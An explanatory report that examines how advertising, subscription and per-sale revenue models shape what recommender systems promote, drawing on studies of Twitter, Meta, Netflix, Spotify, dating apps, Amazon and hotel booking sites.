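Users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the recent ones, and they preferred recent political tweets to ranked ones. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. Milli and colleagues had guessed that the ranked feed would make users happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test for retention and people come back to things that please them. Users did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

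The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted among the twenty or so already collected. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility. Most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. So asking people what they want can produce a feed that is calmer but also more one-sided. A variant did better by ranking the less hostile tweets first when a reader wanted several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

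Twenty tweets is a tiny pool compared with the thousands a platform can choose from, and an engagement model had picked half of the twenty. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A bigger limitation for the question of advertising is that Milli and colleagues measured the effect of ranking by engagement but collected no advertisements or revenue figures.

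### What hostile posts are worth

An advertising platform has a financial reason to keep hostile posts only if those posts lead people to see more advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They gave volunteers a browser extension that hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. People in that group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found signs that toxicity makes people curious, so they may click on toxic content without benefiting from it.

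This is among the most direct evidence available on the incentive. The extension removed one kind of content without changing the platforms' rankers, and advertising exposure fell. But six weeks may be too short to show the full effect. A platform that removed the abuse from everyone's feed might also win back people who had left because of it, which a test on a few volunteers' browsers can't show.

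*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a much larger experiment on an Indian video and image platform. The experiment replaced the personalised feeds of randomly chosen users with random posts, rather than hiding toxic ones. Over a month, these users spent 35% less time on the platform than the comparison group (about 4.5 hours against nearly 7) and saw 27% fewer toxic posts (about 14 against 19). They saw fewer toxic posts because they used the app less, and they saw slightly more per hour, roughly 3.1 against 2.7. They also shared toxic posts at a higher rate, which offset some of the benefit.

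The platform lost advertising revenue because users spent less time on it. In the experiment, the loss was about two rupees per user over the month, or one rupee for every 2.5 fewer toxic posts per user. That is a small amount per user, but across millions of users, a company with a limit on lost revenue would notice it.

None of these experiments changed how a platform earns its money. The Twitter audit and the Indian experiment show effects of personalised ranking, and the browser-extension experiment shows that toxic content raises advertising exposure. Together, they make it plausible that a platform funded by advertising benefits from ranking by engagement and tolerating some hostility. To show that advertising causes these choices, researchers would need to compare rankers on similar services that earn money differently, or on one service before and after it changes how it earns money.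 Without such a comparison, platforms could be making the same choices to retain users, which subscription businesses also try to do.

### When advertisers avoid content

Advertisers also push in the opposite direction, because they don't value all attention equally. In 2017, newspapers found advertisements for well-known brands on extremist YouTube videos. Several large companies then suspended their spending on YouTube, and YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could carry advertisements. The last section's formula used one figure for advertising revenue per hour, but that figure differs from item to item if brands refuse to appear beside some of them.

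In a hypothetical case, a recommender can show a user either an angry political clip that would hold them for three minutes or a cookery video that would hold them for two. If every minute earns the same, the clip earns 50% more. If enough advertisers refuse the clip to halve its revenue per minute, it earns only as much as 1.5 minutes of the cookery video. The cookery video earns more whenever the clip loses more than a third of its revenue per minute.

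In a feed, however, the platform can separate the advertisement from the post, as X does. Suppose that moving the advertisement a few places down recovers four-fifths of the money the clip would have lost. The clip then earns only 10% less per minute than normal, so it is worth 2.7 minutes of ordinary viewing and ranks first again. As a platform gets better at choosing where advertisements go in the feed, advertisers' dislike of a post has less effect on whether the platform promotes it. Separation works less well when an advertiser objects to the platform as a whole, because no position in the feed is then acceptable.

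*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models how these pressures affect moderation, meaning the removal of content. Users in the model differ in how extreme they like their content, so removing the most extreme posts drives some away and attracts others who want something milder. An advertising platform's revenue depends on the size of its audience, while a subscription platform can also charge more when its content suits its users better. The advertising platform is more likely to moderate at all, but when both moderate, the subscription platform does so more aggressively, because it can make up for lost users by charging a higher fee to those who stay.

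Subscription platforms may also have more reason than advertising platforms to develop better moderation software. Moderation software makes mistakes, and reducing them makes the content more pleasant for the users who remain. A subscription platform can capture some of that value through its price. An advertising platform charges its users nothing, so it doesn't necessarily benefit from the improvement.

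In *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms*, Madio and Quinn study brand safety on a platform funded entirely by advertising, where unsafe content puts advertisers' reputations at risk. Compared with what would be best for society, the platform tends to leave up too much unsafe content when advertisers and users both tolerate it, and to remove too much when advertisers dislike content that users enjoy. Madio and Quinn also consider how taxes on social media would change these decisions, which a later section covers.

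Advertising favours whatever holds an audience that brands will pay to reach, which is not always extreme content. A platform may find it profitable to remove a lawful video about war while promoting a spiteful but brand-safe argument about celebrities. Both theories concern removal, but most content that advertisers dislike is too mild for any platform to delete. Measuring how far such content falls in the ranking would require experiments that outsiders have not been able to run.

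### A limit on what enforcement may cost

Advertisers' scruples do not protect users when the advertisements themselves are harmful. In November 2025 Reuters published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, an investigation by Jeff Horwitz based on internal Meta documents. In late 2024 the company projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another document, staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

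Meta's systems banned an advertiser only when they estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, Meta charged suspicious advertisers higher rates, which it described as a deterrent. The higher price makes a suspected scammer less likely to win a place in the feed, but Meta earns more from those who still do.

The documents also contain an example of the revenue guardrails described in the first section. In early 2025, managers told the team that vetted questionable advertisers not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue. Reuters calculated this limit as about $135 million of the $90 billion Meta took in during the first half of the year. At the rate in the other document, higher-risk scam advertising would bring in about $3.5 billion in half a year, so the team could have removed roughly 4% of it before reaching the limit.

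Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in eighteen months. A projection is weaker than a limit, but a team that knows how much revenue its managers expect it to lose still has a reason to stay within that amount.

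The guardrail applied to enforcement, but Meta's advertising recommender also added to users' exposure to scams. It chooses advertisements partly by what a user has responded to before, and according to the documents, people who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more of them.

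## What do recommenders promote when subscribers pay, and how different is it?

*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes how Netflix decided what to recommend when all its revenue came from subscriptions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argued that because members pay monthly and can cancel easily, raising revenue by improving the product is "fairly equivalent" to raising the value members get from it. If so, a subscription recommender should behave quite differently from the engagement-ranked feeds in the last section. But Netflix has had trouble measuring that value, and some of the measures it uses instead would suit an advertising platform just as well.

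### What Netflix tests for

Netflix changed its recommender mainly to improve retention, the share of members who keep paying. It gave groups of members different versions for two to six months, then compared how much each group watched and how many of its members had cancelled.

Only a low single-digit percentage of Netflix members left each month, many of them because a payment failed. A change had to be very good to move retention by even 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small takes about two million members per version when half the members stay. Netflix had 65 million members at the time and usually tested five to ten versions at once. It preferred to test on new members, whose habits had not been shaped by earlier versions, but there were fewer of them, and a free first month delayed any cancellations.

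Netflix tracked viewing as well as retention, because changes that increased viewing also tended to improve retention. Several times a year it found a clear success, in which members used the changed feature more, watched more overall and cancelled less. More often, viewing rose by too little to affect retention. More often still, a feature gained viewing only by drawing it from other parts of the service. If retention rose but viewing did not, Netflix assumed the result was chance and ran the test again, and the gain usually disappeared. Retesting is a sensible way to deal with noise, but it meant that a change that kept members subscribed without increasing their viewing had to succeed twice before Netflix accepted the result.

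Viewing time is also a flawed measure, because a sixty-episode series can take several weeks to watch and a film takes one evening. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought that counting hours gave far too much credit to long series, but that counting the different titles people tried probably gave too much to films.

Personalisation spread viewing on Netflix over many more titles. By one measure, Netflix's ranker showed members a range of titles about four times as wide as a list of the most popular titles would have. But popularity still helped. When Netflix tested two lists of similar titles for people who had watched *House of Cards*, the list that leaned more towards popular titles did better than the one that looked more relevant and included the original version of the series.

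Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also pointed out that Netflix could serve small audiences that broadcast television could not, because they bring in too little advertising revenue to justify a broadcast slot. But YouTube, which is funded mainly by advertising, also carries videos for tiny audiences, so personalisation probably matters more than the monthly fee for serving them.

### Turning renewal into a training signal

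Netflix can use A/B tests to find which of a few finished systems keeps more members. But to train a system, engineers need a measure of each recommendation's success soon after it is made. Renewal comes too late and depends on far more than any single recommendation. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024), which addresses the same problem at Spotify, compares it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects someone's lifetime health.

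Netflix trains its recommender on a proxy reward, a score calculated from what a member does with a recommended title. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as a contextual bandit, a model that chooses an action in a given situation and learns from the resulting reward. The situation is a member's visit, and the action is the choice of what to show. The simplest reward is 1 if the member plays the title and 0 otherwise, but a system that optimizes too heavily for plays promotes clickbait. The proxy reward therefore combines several signals, such as whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up.

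An invented example shows what this changes. Suppose the reward is 0.1 for a play, another 0.5 for finishing and another 0.4 for a thumbs-up:

| Title | Chance of play | Chance of finishing | Chance of thumbs-up | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller with a striking poster | 40% | 10% | 3% | 0.102 |
| Slow drama | 25% | 20% | 8% | 0.157 |

The thriller ranks first if only plays count, and the drama ranks first on the combined reward.

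Engineers develop such a reward by repeating four steps. They form a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates lasting satisfaction, write a new reward that includes it, train a new model to maximise that reward, and run an A/B test to see whether members are better off. The test connects the reward to retention, which Pan and colleagues call Netflix's "north star".

Some signals arrive late or never. A member may take weeks to finish a series, and many people never press the thumb button. If Netflix waited for complete information, its model would be out of date and particularly bad at recommending new releases, so it predicts the missing signals from what the member has done so far. With the invented numbers, someone who has watched two episodes and has a 60% chance of finishing the series would generate a reward of 0.1 for the play, 0.3 for the likely completion and a little for a possible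 thumbs-up. The prediction improves as the weeks pass.

**A better model can leave members worse off.** More informative data or a better design often helps a model predict the proxy more accurately on past data. Yet Pan and colleagues often found in A/B tests that such a model didn't change members' long-term satisfaction, or reduced it. They attribute this to gaps between the proxy and what members want. A crude model may not distinguish the shows a member will finish out of habit from the ones they will love, so it recommends some of each. A more accurate model that is rewarded equally for both can identify the habit-forming shows reliably and recommend more of them. This is the Goodhart's law problem from the first section, occurring at a company with a strong financial interest in avoiding it.

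When a more accurate model doesn't help members in a test, Netflix's engineers adjust the reward until the extra accuracy does help. The method depends heavily on that test, so a fault in the reward would go unnoticed if it didn't affect cancellations or viewing within a few months.

### Spotify's sixty-day test

Spotify has tested directly what happens when a recommender aims further ahead. Its standard system for suggesting unfamiliar podcasts chose the show that a user was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues built an alternative that ranked shows by this score:

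score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with the show)

They estimated the later days from people with similar tastes who had discovered the show more than sixty days earlier. In a hypothetical case, a user has a 10% chance of trying podcast A and would return on two days after the first, which gives a score of 0.10 × 3 = 0.3. The user has a 6% chance of trying podcast B but would return on nine days, which gives a score of 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. The standard system would recommend A, and the alternative would recommend B.

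In an A/B test across twelve markets, each user saw one recommendation on a home screen banner. For 37% of users, every version of the system picked the same show. Among the rest, users who got the long-term recommendation were less likely to try the show than users who got the standard one. But over the next sixty days, the long-term group listened to the recommended show for 81% more minutes and on 32% more days. Median listening time was also more than 80% higher, so the result was not produced by a few devoted fans.

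These percentages cover only the recommended show, and the banner offered a short list that editors had picked from Spotify's own exclusive podcasts. A nine-week test on a row of recommendations, with tens of thousands of eligible shows, measured the effect on all podcast listening. By the eighth week, users of the long-term version were listening to 1.7% more minutes of podcasts than users of the standard one. The number of people who made a "lasting discovery", a new show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total, rose by 5.4%. The gain in listening built up over weeks, so a shorter test would have badly underestimated it.

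The approach worked partly because it tracked one show at a time. In trials on past data, methods that used a user's total listening needed up to 120,000 times as many observations. Spotify's target was still days of listening, and the reported results don't show whether more people renewed. They also don't show that total listening rose, since some of the extra podcast minutes may have replaced music.

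The method does not require a subscription. A service that sells advertising would also like people to form a habit of returning to a show, and Spotify has both paying and ad-supported listeners.

### Do advertising platforms want the same thing?

There is a serious argument that subscriptions and advertising lead to much the same recommender. An advertising platform that counts enough future income ranks much like a subscription service, as in the time-horizon example. On this view, platforms rank by clicks and replies mainly because doing so brings people back, and they would stop ranking by any kind of engagement that drove people away.

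Cunningham and colleagues provide much of the evidence for this view. Several companies kept some users on roughly chronological feeds, and those users were less likely to stay, an effect that lasted for months or years. In a shorter Facebook test in 2018, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

Some kinds of engagement also do more for retention than others. Participants in their workshop thought that active choices, such as writing a long comment, saving a post or following its author, did the most. A platform that optimized only for activity in the current session would have less reason to treat these differently from an idle click.

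Most platforms also give weight to quality scores, which rate an item for traits such as informativeness or toxicity, regardless of who sees it. This often reduces engagement. Many workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, and Facebook found the same in an internal analysis in 2019. The conflict was worst for politics and health. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms at the workshop had also changed their ranking for political and health content. Accepting less engagement now for higher quality suggests that platforms expect a later benefit. Participants generally believed that many quality measures raise long-term retention, which fits the Facebook and YouTube tests described in the first section.

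Quality scores also seem to keep out some poor material. When Facebook and Instagram moved users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have other reasons to care about quality. They may want to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores or the press, or they may think promoting quality is right. So using quality scores doesn't prove that a platform is aiming for retention. The evidence also comes largely from people who work at the companies, and a company can have retention as its general goal while rewarding its staff for something else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that employees' performance measures are often strongly tied to engagement.

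Other platforms also survey their users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items in their ranking, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. One company said the correlation between the answers its model predicted and the answers users gave was only about 0.2. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

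### Asking people whether they will return

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users of a large social media platform, right after a recommended video, how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected nearly 64,000 answers in 18 countries, and asked other users whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time.

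They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model with detailed information on users' behaviour was right 78% of the time. Adding users' answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, but adding their answers to either of the other questions made no significant difference.

For ranking, the researchers trained a model to estimate how any user would answer the question about returning. Videos with a high predicted chance of a positive answer moved up, and those with a low chance moved down. A 14-day A/B test gave these results, among others:

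| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Bakhshi and colleagues sometimes describe these changes as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for a count such as sessions per user. Sessions rose by about three for every 10,000, an increase only just distinguishable from zero. The fall in complaints is much clearer. The test gives good evidence that asking about future visits can remove videos people dislike, and slight evidence that it brings users back more often. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish any longer-term benefit to users.

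The study supports convergence in one respect, since researchers at an advertising-funded company built a ranking signal around whether people return. But it also shows that returning differs from being satisfied, because users' answers about whether a video was worth their time did not help the model predict who would return the next day. A platform could therefore become very good at retaining people without giving them more of what they consider worthwhile. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) proposes checking for this with outside surveys on whether users regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control over it.

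"Retention" also covers two different outcomes. Bakhshi and colleagues counted people as returning only if they watched more than a small minimum of recommended videos the next day. Netflix counts members as retained if they keep paying, whether or not they watch anything.

### What an extra hour is worth

Advertising and subscription services still differ in what they earn from extra time spent by a user who would stay anyway. If a user is certain to come back tomorrow, another half-hour tonight earns Meta about 47 cents at EMARKETER's average rate, but earns a subscription service nothing and may cost it a royalty.

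The difference should therefore be greatest for the heaviest users. A member who watches Netflix every evening is very likely to renew, so Netflix gains little by getting them to watch for three hours instead of two. It gains much more by finding something good for a member who has hardly opened the app this month, one of those Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe as "on the fence". An advertising platform has a reason to do both. This matters for compulsive use because the people most at risk of it are probably among the heaviest users.

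Netflix's choice of statistics could reinforce the difference. It compared test groups partly by median hours watched, which doesn't change if people who already watch a lot watch even more. An advertising business would care about total hours, since it can sell advertisements in every extra hour.

But a service acts on this difference only if its measurements reflect it. A subscription service that defaults to ranking by expected hours will promote long viewing to everyone, including members who were never going to cancel. Outsiders will find it hard to tell this apart from convergence that occurs because both companies want people to return. Services that have changed how they earn money offer a better test, and a later section looks at them.

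A service can also keep collecting a monthly fee without recommending anything subscribers enjoy, if cancelling is awkward or they forget to do it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's claim that revenue follows value depended on members being able to cancel easily.

### When a good match loses the customer

Members of a film service are more likely to stay if they find something wonderful to watch. But a member of a dating service who finds a lasting partner stops paying, so the best recommendation there can have a negative value under the subscription formula.

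Suppose a dating app expects another $100 in fees from a member. Showing the member either profile A or profile B would raise the chance of renewal by one percentage point, worth $1, because an attractive profile encourages people to keep looking. Profile A also has a 3% chance of leading to a lasting relationship, which would cost the app $3 in expected fees. Profile B has a 0.5% chance, which would cost it 50 cents. Overall, the app loses $2 by showing A and gains 50 cents by showing B, even though A is better for the member. The example leaves out reputation, which matters because happy couples tell their friends and an app that never works will struggle to find new customers.

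*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2024) models this conflict for a dating platform with no competitors. Users differ in desirability, and everyone prefers a more desirable partner. Each period, a user pays a fee or sees advertisements, meets one person the platform recommends, and accepts or declines. Two users who accept each other leave the platform. A couple's value is the product of the partners' desirability, so total value is highest when people of similar desirability are matched. If two people are rated 2 and two are rated 1, pairing equals gives 4 + 1 = 5, while mixed pairs give 2 + 2 = 4.

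The platform earns money only from people who are still searching. In the version with two levels of desirability, it introduces highly desirable users to less desirable ones more often than to each other. If the more desirable person declines, both have to pay for another round. The platform has to offer enough good introductions to keep users from giving up, and detailed data about them can make the matching worse by helping it estimate the minimum.

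The platform gains from delay whether it charges by the month or shows advertisements, so here the two revenue models misalign its interests with users' in the same way. A single fee at the start would remove that gain. Gieselmann suggests that platforms might avoid such a fee because users may dislike paying up front but tolerate advertisements, or because users may overestimate their appeal and expect to need only a month or two.

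Wittbrodt (2025), in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. This model also has a single platform that tries to earn as much as possible, but the platform doesn't know how desirable its users are. It lets them choose among plans with different prices and different mixes of people to meet. A company selling ordinary goods might make its cheap version worse so that richer customers pay for the better one. If a matching platform tried this by giving less desirable users unsuitable introductions, it would have to introduce them to more desirable people. That would make the cheap plan more attractive to the users the platform wants on the expensive one.

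Poor matching destroys value and forces the platform to lower its top price. The platform does best by matching users of similar desirability, although it may exclude less desirable users. This holds even if users pay only while they are single. Wittbrodt's result requires less desirable users to be willing to accept each other. If they hold out for someone more desirable, poor matching can become profitable.

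The disagreement seems to depend largely on what the platform knows about its users and how it charges them. Gieselmann's platform can rank users from their data, while Wittbrodt's has to get them to reveal their desirability through the plan they buy. The models also differ in that couples leave Gieselmann's platform for good, whereas those on Wittbrodt's eventually separate and search again, which resembles recruitment more than marriage. An app with detailed user data and one flat price looks more like Gieselmann's case.

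Competition can weaken a matchmaker's motive to delay matches, but doesn't always remove it. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, find that when customers value matchmaking highly, a matchmaker with more power over prices provides worse technology. Even competing matchmakers may offer ineffective technology if customers are patient. A service is more useful when it has more members, so each couple that matches and leaves makes it less attractive to everyone still searching.

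In INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, Wu and Padmanabhan recall a recruitment executive who complained that good matching was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them. In response, the firm tried less effective technology. Wu and Padmanabhan stress that they are not accusing matchmakers of deliberately providing poor service, and they suggest commissions or larger upfront fees as a remedy.

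Data from a real dating service show that retention and users' interests coincide when users have few matches. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) found that people with few matches on a large Japanese platform were much more likely to leave within the next month. A match here means only that two people liked each other's profiles. The first few matches made the most difference.

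A recommender that maximises total matches sends many of them to popular people, who would have stayed on the platform anyway. A study described by Carnegie Mellon University found this sort of bias towards popular users on a dating platform. Kishimoto and colleagues estimate how each person's chance of staying rises with matches, and recommend the pairing that adds most to the two people's combined chances. In tests on simulated data and data from the Japanese platform, this method kept more users than maximising matches or giving people a fair share of exposure.

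Such a system is an improvement for someone with no matches. But it measures only whether users stay, so it treats a user who leaves with a partner the same as one who leaves in frustration. When two profiles are equally likely to produce a match, nothing in its objective favors the one more likely to lead to a relationship, and if the system learned to predict relationships, that objective would favor profiles less likely to lead to one.

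Tinder recently changed its recommender's objective to something a little closer to what users want. DatingNews' *Tinder changed its algorithm to favor profiles likely to lead to conversations* reports that the recommender used to balance likes, retention and revenue. Tinder is one of the few companies to have openly named revenue as an objective for ranking people. Since July 2026, it has ranked profiles by the chance that two users will match and then exchange messages at least six times, an outcome it calls a "Spark". A conversation is better evidence of interest than a like, but it still takes place inside the app, and two people can exchange six messages without ever meeting.

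Spencer Rascoff, the chief executive of Tinder's owner, Match Group, had told investors that changes to improve users' outcomes would involve "short-term revenue trade-offs". In the same call, transcribed in AllMind AI's *Match Group Q4 2025 Match Group Inc Earnings Call*, he predicted that Tinder's direct revenue would fall in 2026 about as fast as in 2025. Match Group already had a reason to accept that, because a dating company gains less from holding on to single people when many of them are leaving anyway. Its *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* reports that the company's paying users fell by 5% in a year, to 13.8 million.

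## What do recommenders promote when each sale pays?

A shop that earns a margin on each product, a booking site that takes a commission on each hotel stay, and a video store that charges for each film make money only when customers buy. These businesses have no reason to hold people's attention for its own sake, but they do have a reason to care which of several suitable products people buy, because some earn them more than others. Steering means recommending an item more than the user's interest warrants because it earns the business more or costs it less.

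### Ranking for the shop and ranking for the buyer

Under the per-item formula, a shop ranks products by the chance of a purchase times the margin. A ranking designed for the buyer would replace the margin with the buyer's gain, which is the most that person would have paid minus the price. Economists call the total of these gains consumer surplus. Here are three pairs of headphones with invented figures:

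| Headphones | Chance of purchase | Margin | Buyer's gain | Expected margin | Expected gain for buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $60 | 5% | $9 | $30 | $0.45 | $1.50 |
| B: $80 | 3% | $20 | $15 | $0.60 | $0.45 |
| C: $200 | 0.2% | $60 | $10 | $0.12 | $0.02 |

The shop puts B first, but the buyer would prefer A. Both put C last because hardly anyone buys it, even though it has by far the highest margin. If B's chance of purchase fell below 2.25%, the shop would put A first too. A shop can favour high margins only among products that people are fairly likely to buy.

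The conflict remains even when every seller pays the same percentage. At a 15% commission, a booking site earns $22.50 from a $150 room and $15 from a $100 room, so it gains by ranking the $150 room first whenever that room is more than two-thirds as likely to be booked as the $100 room.

Recommendations can still leave both retailers and customers better off than they would be without them. Wan, Kumar and Li (2020), in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers*, estimated from a field experiment at a retailer that recommendations created a surplus worth 3.8% of sales. The retailer captured two-thirds of it as extra revenue, and customers got the rest by finding lower prices. The estimate doesn't show how much more customers would have gained from a recommender built only for them.

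### What happened when sellers ranked for profit

The best estimate of that difference comes from an experiment in a multinational telecoms company's video store, where households paid for each film they rented (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021, *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*). The researchers added a row of fifteen films to the store's screen for more than 600,000 households. Over six months, they randomly varied which films each household saw, the order of the films, and whether the household paid the usual price or a discounted one.

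People were less sensitive to price for films in the first two positions on the left of the row. For households on the premium plan, a 10% price rise reduced rentals by about 2.3% there and 3% elsewhere. The company can therefore gain by putting a high-margin film in those positions, while customers may be better off with a cheaper film there. In the researchers' model, these interests conflict only when the films' costs to the company fall in a middle range. When both films cost the company very little, or both cost it a lot, the same order suits the company and its customers.

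Zhang and colleagues used these estimates to simulate different rankings of 1,000 random sets of films. On average, the most profitable order gave customers 8.4% less surplus than the order that was best for them, and 28.7% less for the worst set. Using the customers' best order would have reduced the company's profit by 7.2%. But the most profitable order left customers no worse off than simple methods that many companies use, such as listing the most-rented or highest-rated films first, so customers might not complain if a company switched from a bestseller list to a profit ranking.

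The row produced only 2,238 rentals, so the estimates are rough. The position effect also came from popular, recent and well-rated films. It seemed to fade after the first four months, perhaps because households learned that the first film wasn't always the best. If so, a store with many new customers has more to gain from steering than one whose customers know it well.

In *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations*, Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione (2016) emailed some customers recommendations chosen for relevance alone and others recommendations chosen to balance relevance and profit. Customers who got the profit-weighted recommendations used them and bought at about the same rate as the others, and the company made more profit. A survey at the end found no significant difference in trust.

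This result is encouraging for sellers, but the formula tested still included relevance, and trust may take longer to fall than one experiment lasts. In the simulation by Ghanem and colleagues described earlier, the provider that ignored customers' tastes also did well at first. Jannach and Adomavicius cite another study in which irrelevant or biased recommendations significantly reduced trust, so whether customers lose trust probably depends on how far the seller departs from what they want and whether they can tell.

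### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside other companies' products. Ranking its own products higher than they deserve would be what economists call self-preferencing. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) looked for it in the real searches of 184 frequent shoppers, who installed a browser extension that recorded 228,281 search results.

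Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. Much of this gap came from their lower prices and larger number of reviews. After the researchers accounted for price, ratings, delivery speed and how well the product's title matched the search, Amazon's brands still ranked 3.8 places higher. Products whose sellers had paid for placement had a 6.6-place advantage. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers got no clear advantage, so name recognition alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

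Farronato and colleagues could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, so they could not rule out that Amazon's brands rank well because they sell well. They also had no data on profit margins. Amazon may keep a larger share of the price on its own brands, but these were about 30% cheaper than similar products, so it may not earn more money per sale.

A change in Amazon's results in late 2023 is another kind of evidence. For *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites and collected more than 8 million listings. Amazon's products ranked 24 places better than predicted from their price, ratings and a few other features. That is far more than 3.8 places, probably in part because Waldfogel used lists about twice as long and adjusted for fewer features.

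In September 2023 the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from other sellers. About two months later, the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands fell from roughly 30 places to 20, while other major brands stayed where they were. The appeal of Amazon's products is unlikely to have changed so suddenly, which suggests that Amazon had been favouring them and cut back under pressure.

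Yet individual Amazon products fell by only about two places. Most of the change came from changes in which Amazon products appeared in the results, so changes to Amazon's product range could explain some of it. The drop also occurred outside Europe, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued Amazon in the same month, so Waldfogel could not attribute it to the European law alone. Amazon told the EU that its ranking models "do not differentiate" between its own products and those of others.

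Results also depend on what researchers count as favouritism. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) measured how visible each offer was across an entire Amazon site, rather than its position in particular searches, and found almost no evidence of self-preferencing in three countries. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) propose calling a ranking biased only if another order could help either buyers or sellers without hurting the other group. By that definition, a ranking that hurts buyers to raise sellers' profits isn't necessarily biased. Applying the definition requires sales figures, which platforms rarely share.

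Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), who had studied the 184 shoppers, later asked in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* whether the practice harms buyers. In a field experiment, they hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers. These shoppers bought similar products instead, without searching harder or moving to other sites. Using a model fitted to the results, the economists estimated that removing the brands altogether would reduce consumer surplus by about 5.4% in the short run. About a tenth of the loss would come from other sellers raising their prices.

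In the model, moving Amazon's brands down the results without removing them didn't benefit consumers, because some people prefer Amazon's products and benefit from finding them quickly. The estimate covers only the short run, so it doesn't show whether favouring Amazon's brands discourages other companies from developing new products. Farronato and colleagues disclose that Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.

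### Hotels that charge less elsewhere

Booking sites can lose a commission when someone finds a hotel on the site and then books it for less elsewhere. Suppose a $100 room has a 4% chance of being booked each time someone sees it, and the site takes a 15% commission. Each view then earns the site an average of 60 cents. If the hotel offers the room for $88 on its own website, and a third of the guests who would have booked through the site book there instead, the average falls to 40 cents. A rival hotel that earns the site 50 cents per view now ranks higher. A site that ranks hotels by accurate predictions of commission will therefore move a hotel down when it becomes a better deal, even if nobody programmed a penalty.

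Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2018), in *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, tested for this on Booking.com and Expedia. They collected daily search results for 250 cities in 13 countries between July 2016 and January 2017, along with the prices the same hotels charged elsewhere. By comparing each hotel with itself over time, they removed the effect of lasting differences in quality. The table shows how a hotel's position changed with its prices and the fees it paid:

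| Change | Booking.com | Expedia |
|---|---|---|
| Site's price 10% above the hotel's own website | 1.0 place worse | 3.4 places worse |
| Site's price 10% above the rival booking site | 0.8 places worse | 3.9 places worse |
| Site's price up by €100 | 4.9 places better | 11.5 places worse |
| Hotel joins Booking.com's Preferred Partner programme | 74.8 places better | n/a |

The penalties for lower prices elsewhere are small compared with the average positions of 108 on Booking.com and 134 on Expedia. They were clearest when the price gap was 10% or more. The penalty for undercutting Booking.com on the hotel's own website is the less certain result, because it was no longer significant when Hunold and colleagues looked only at searches for a room that same night.

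Paying more commission had a far larger effect. Hotels in the Preferred Partner programme pay Booking.com a higher rate in return for "extra visibility". The estimated effect of 75 places is uncertain because few hotels changed their status during the study, but nobody disputes that paying more improves a hotel's position. Expedia told hotels that their commission rate affected their position. A traveller who sees a list headed "Our top picks" or "Recommended" may not realise that commission affects the order.

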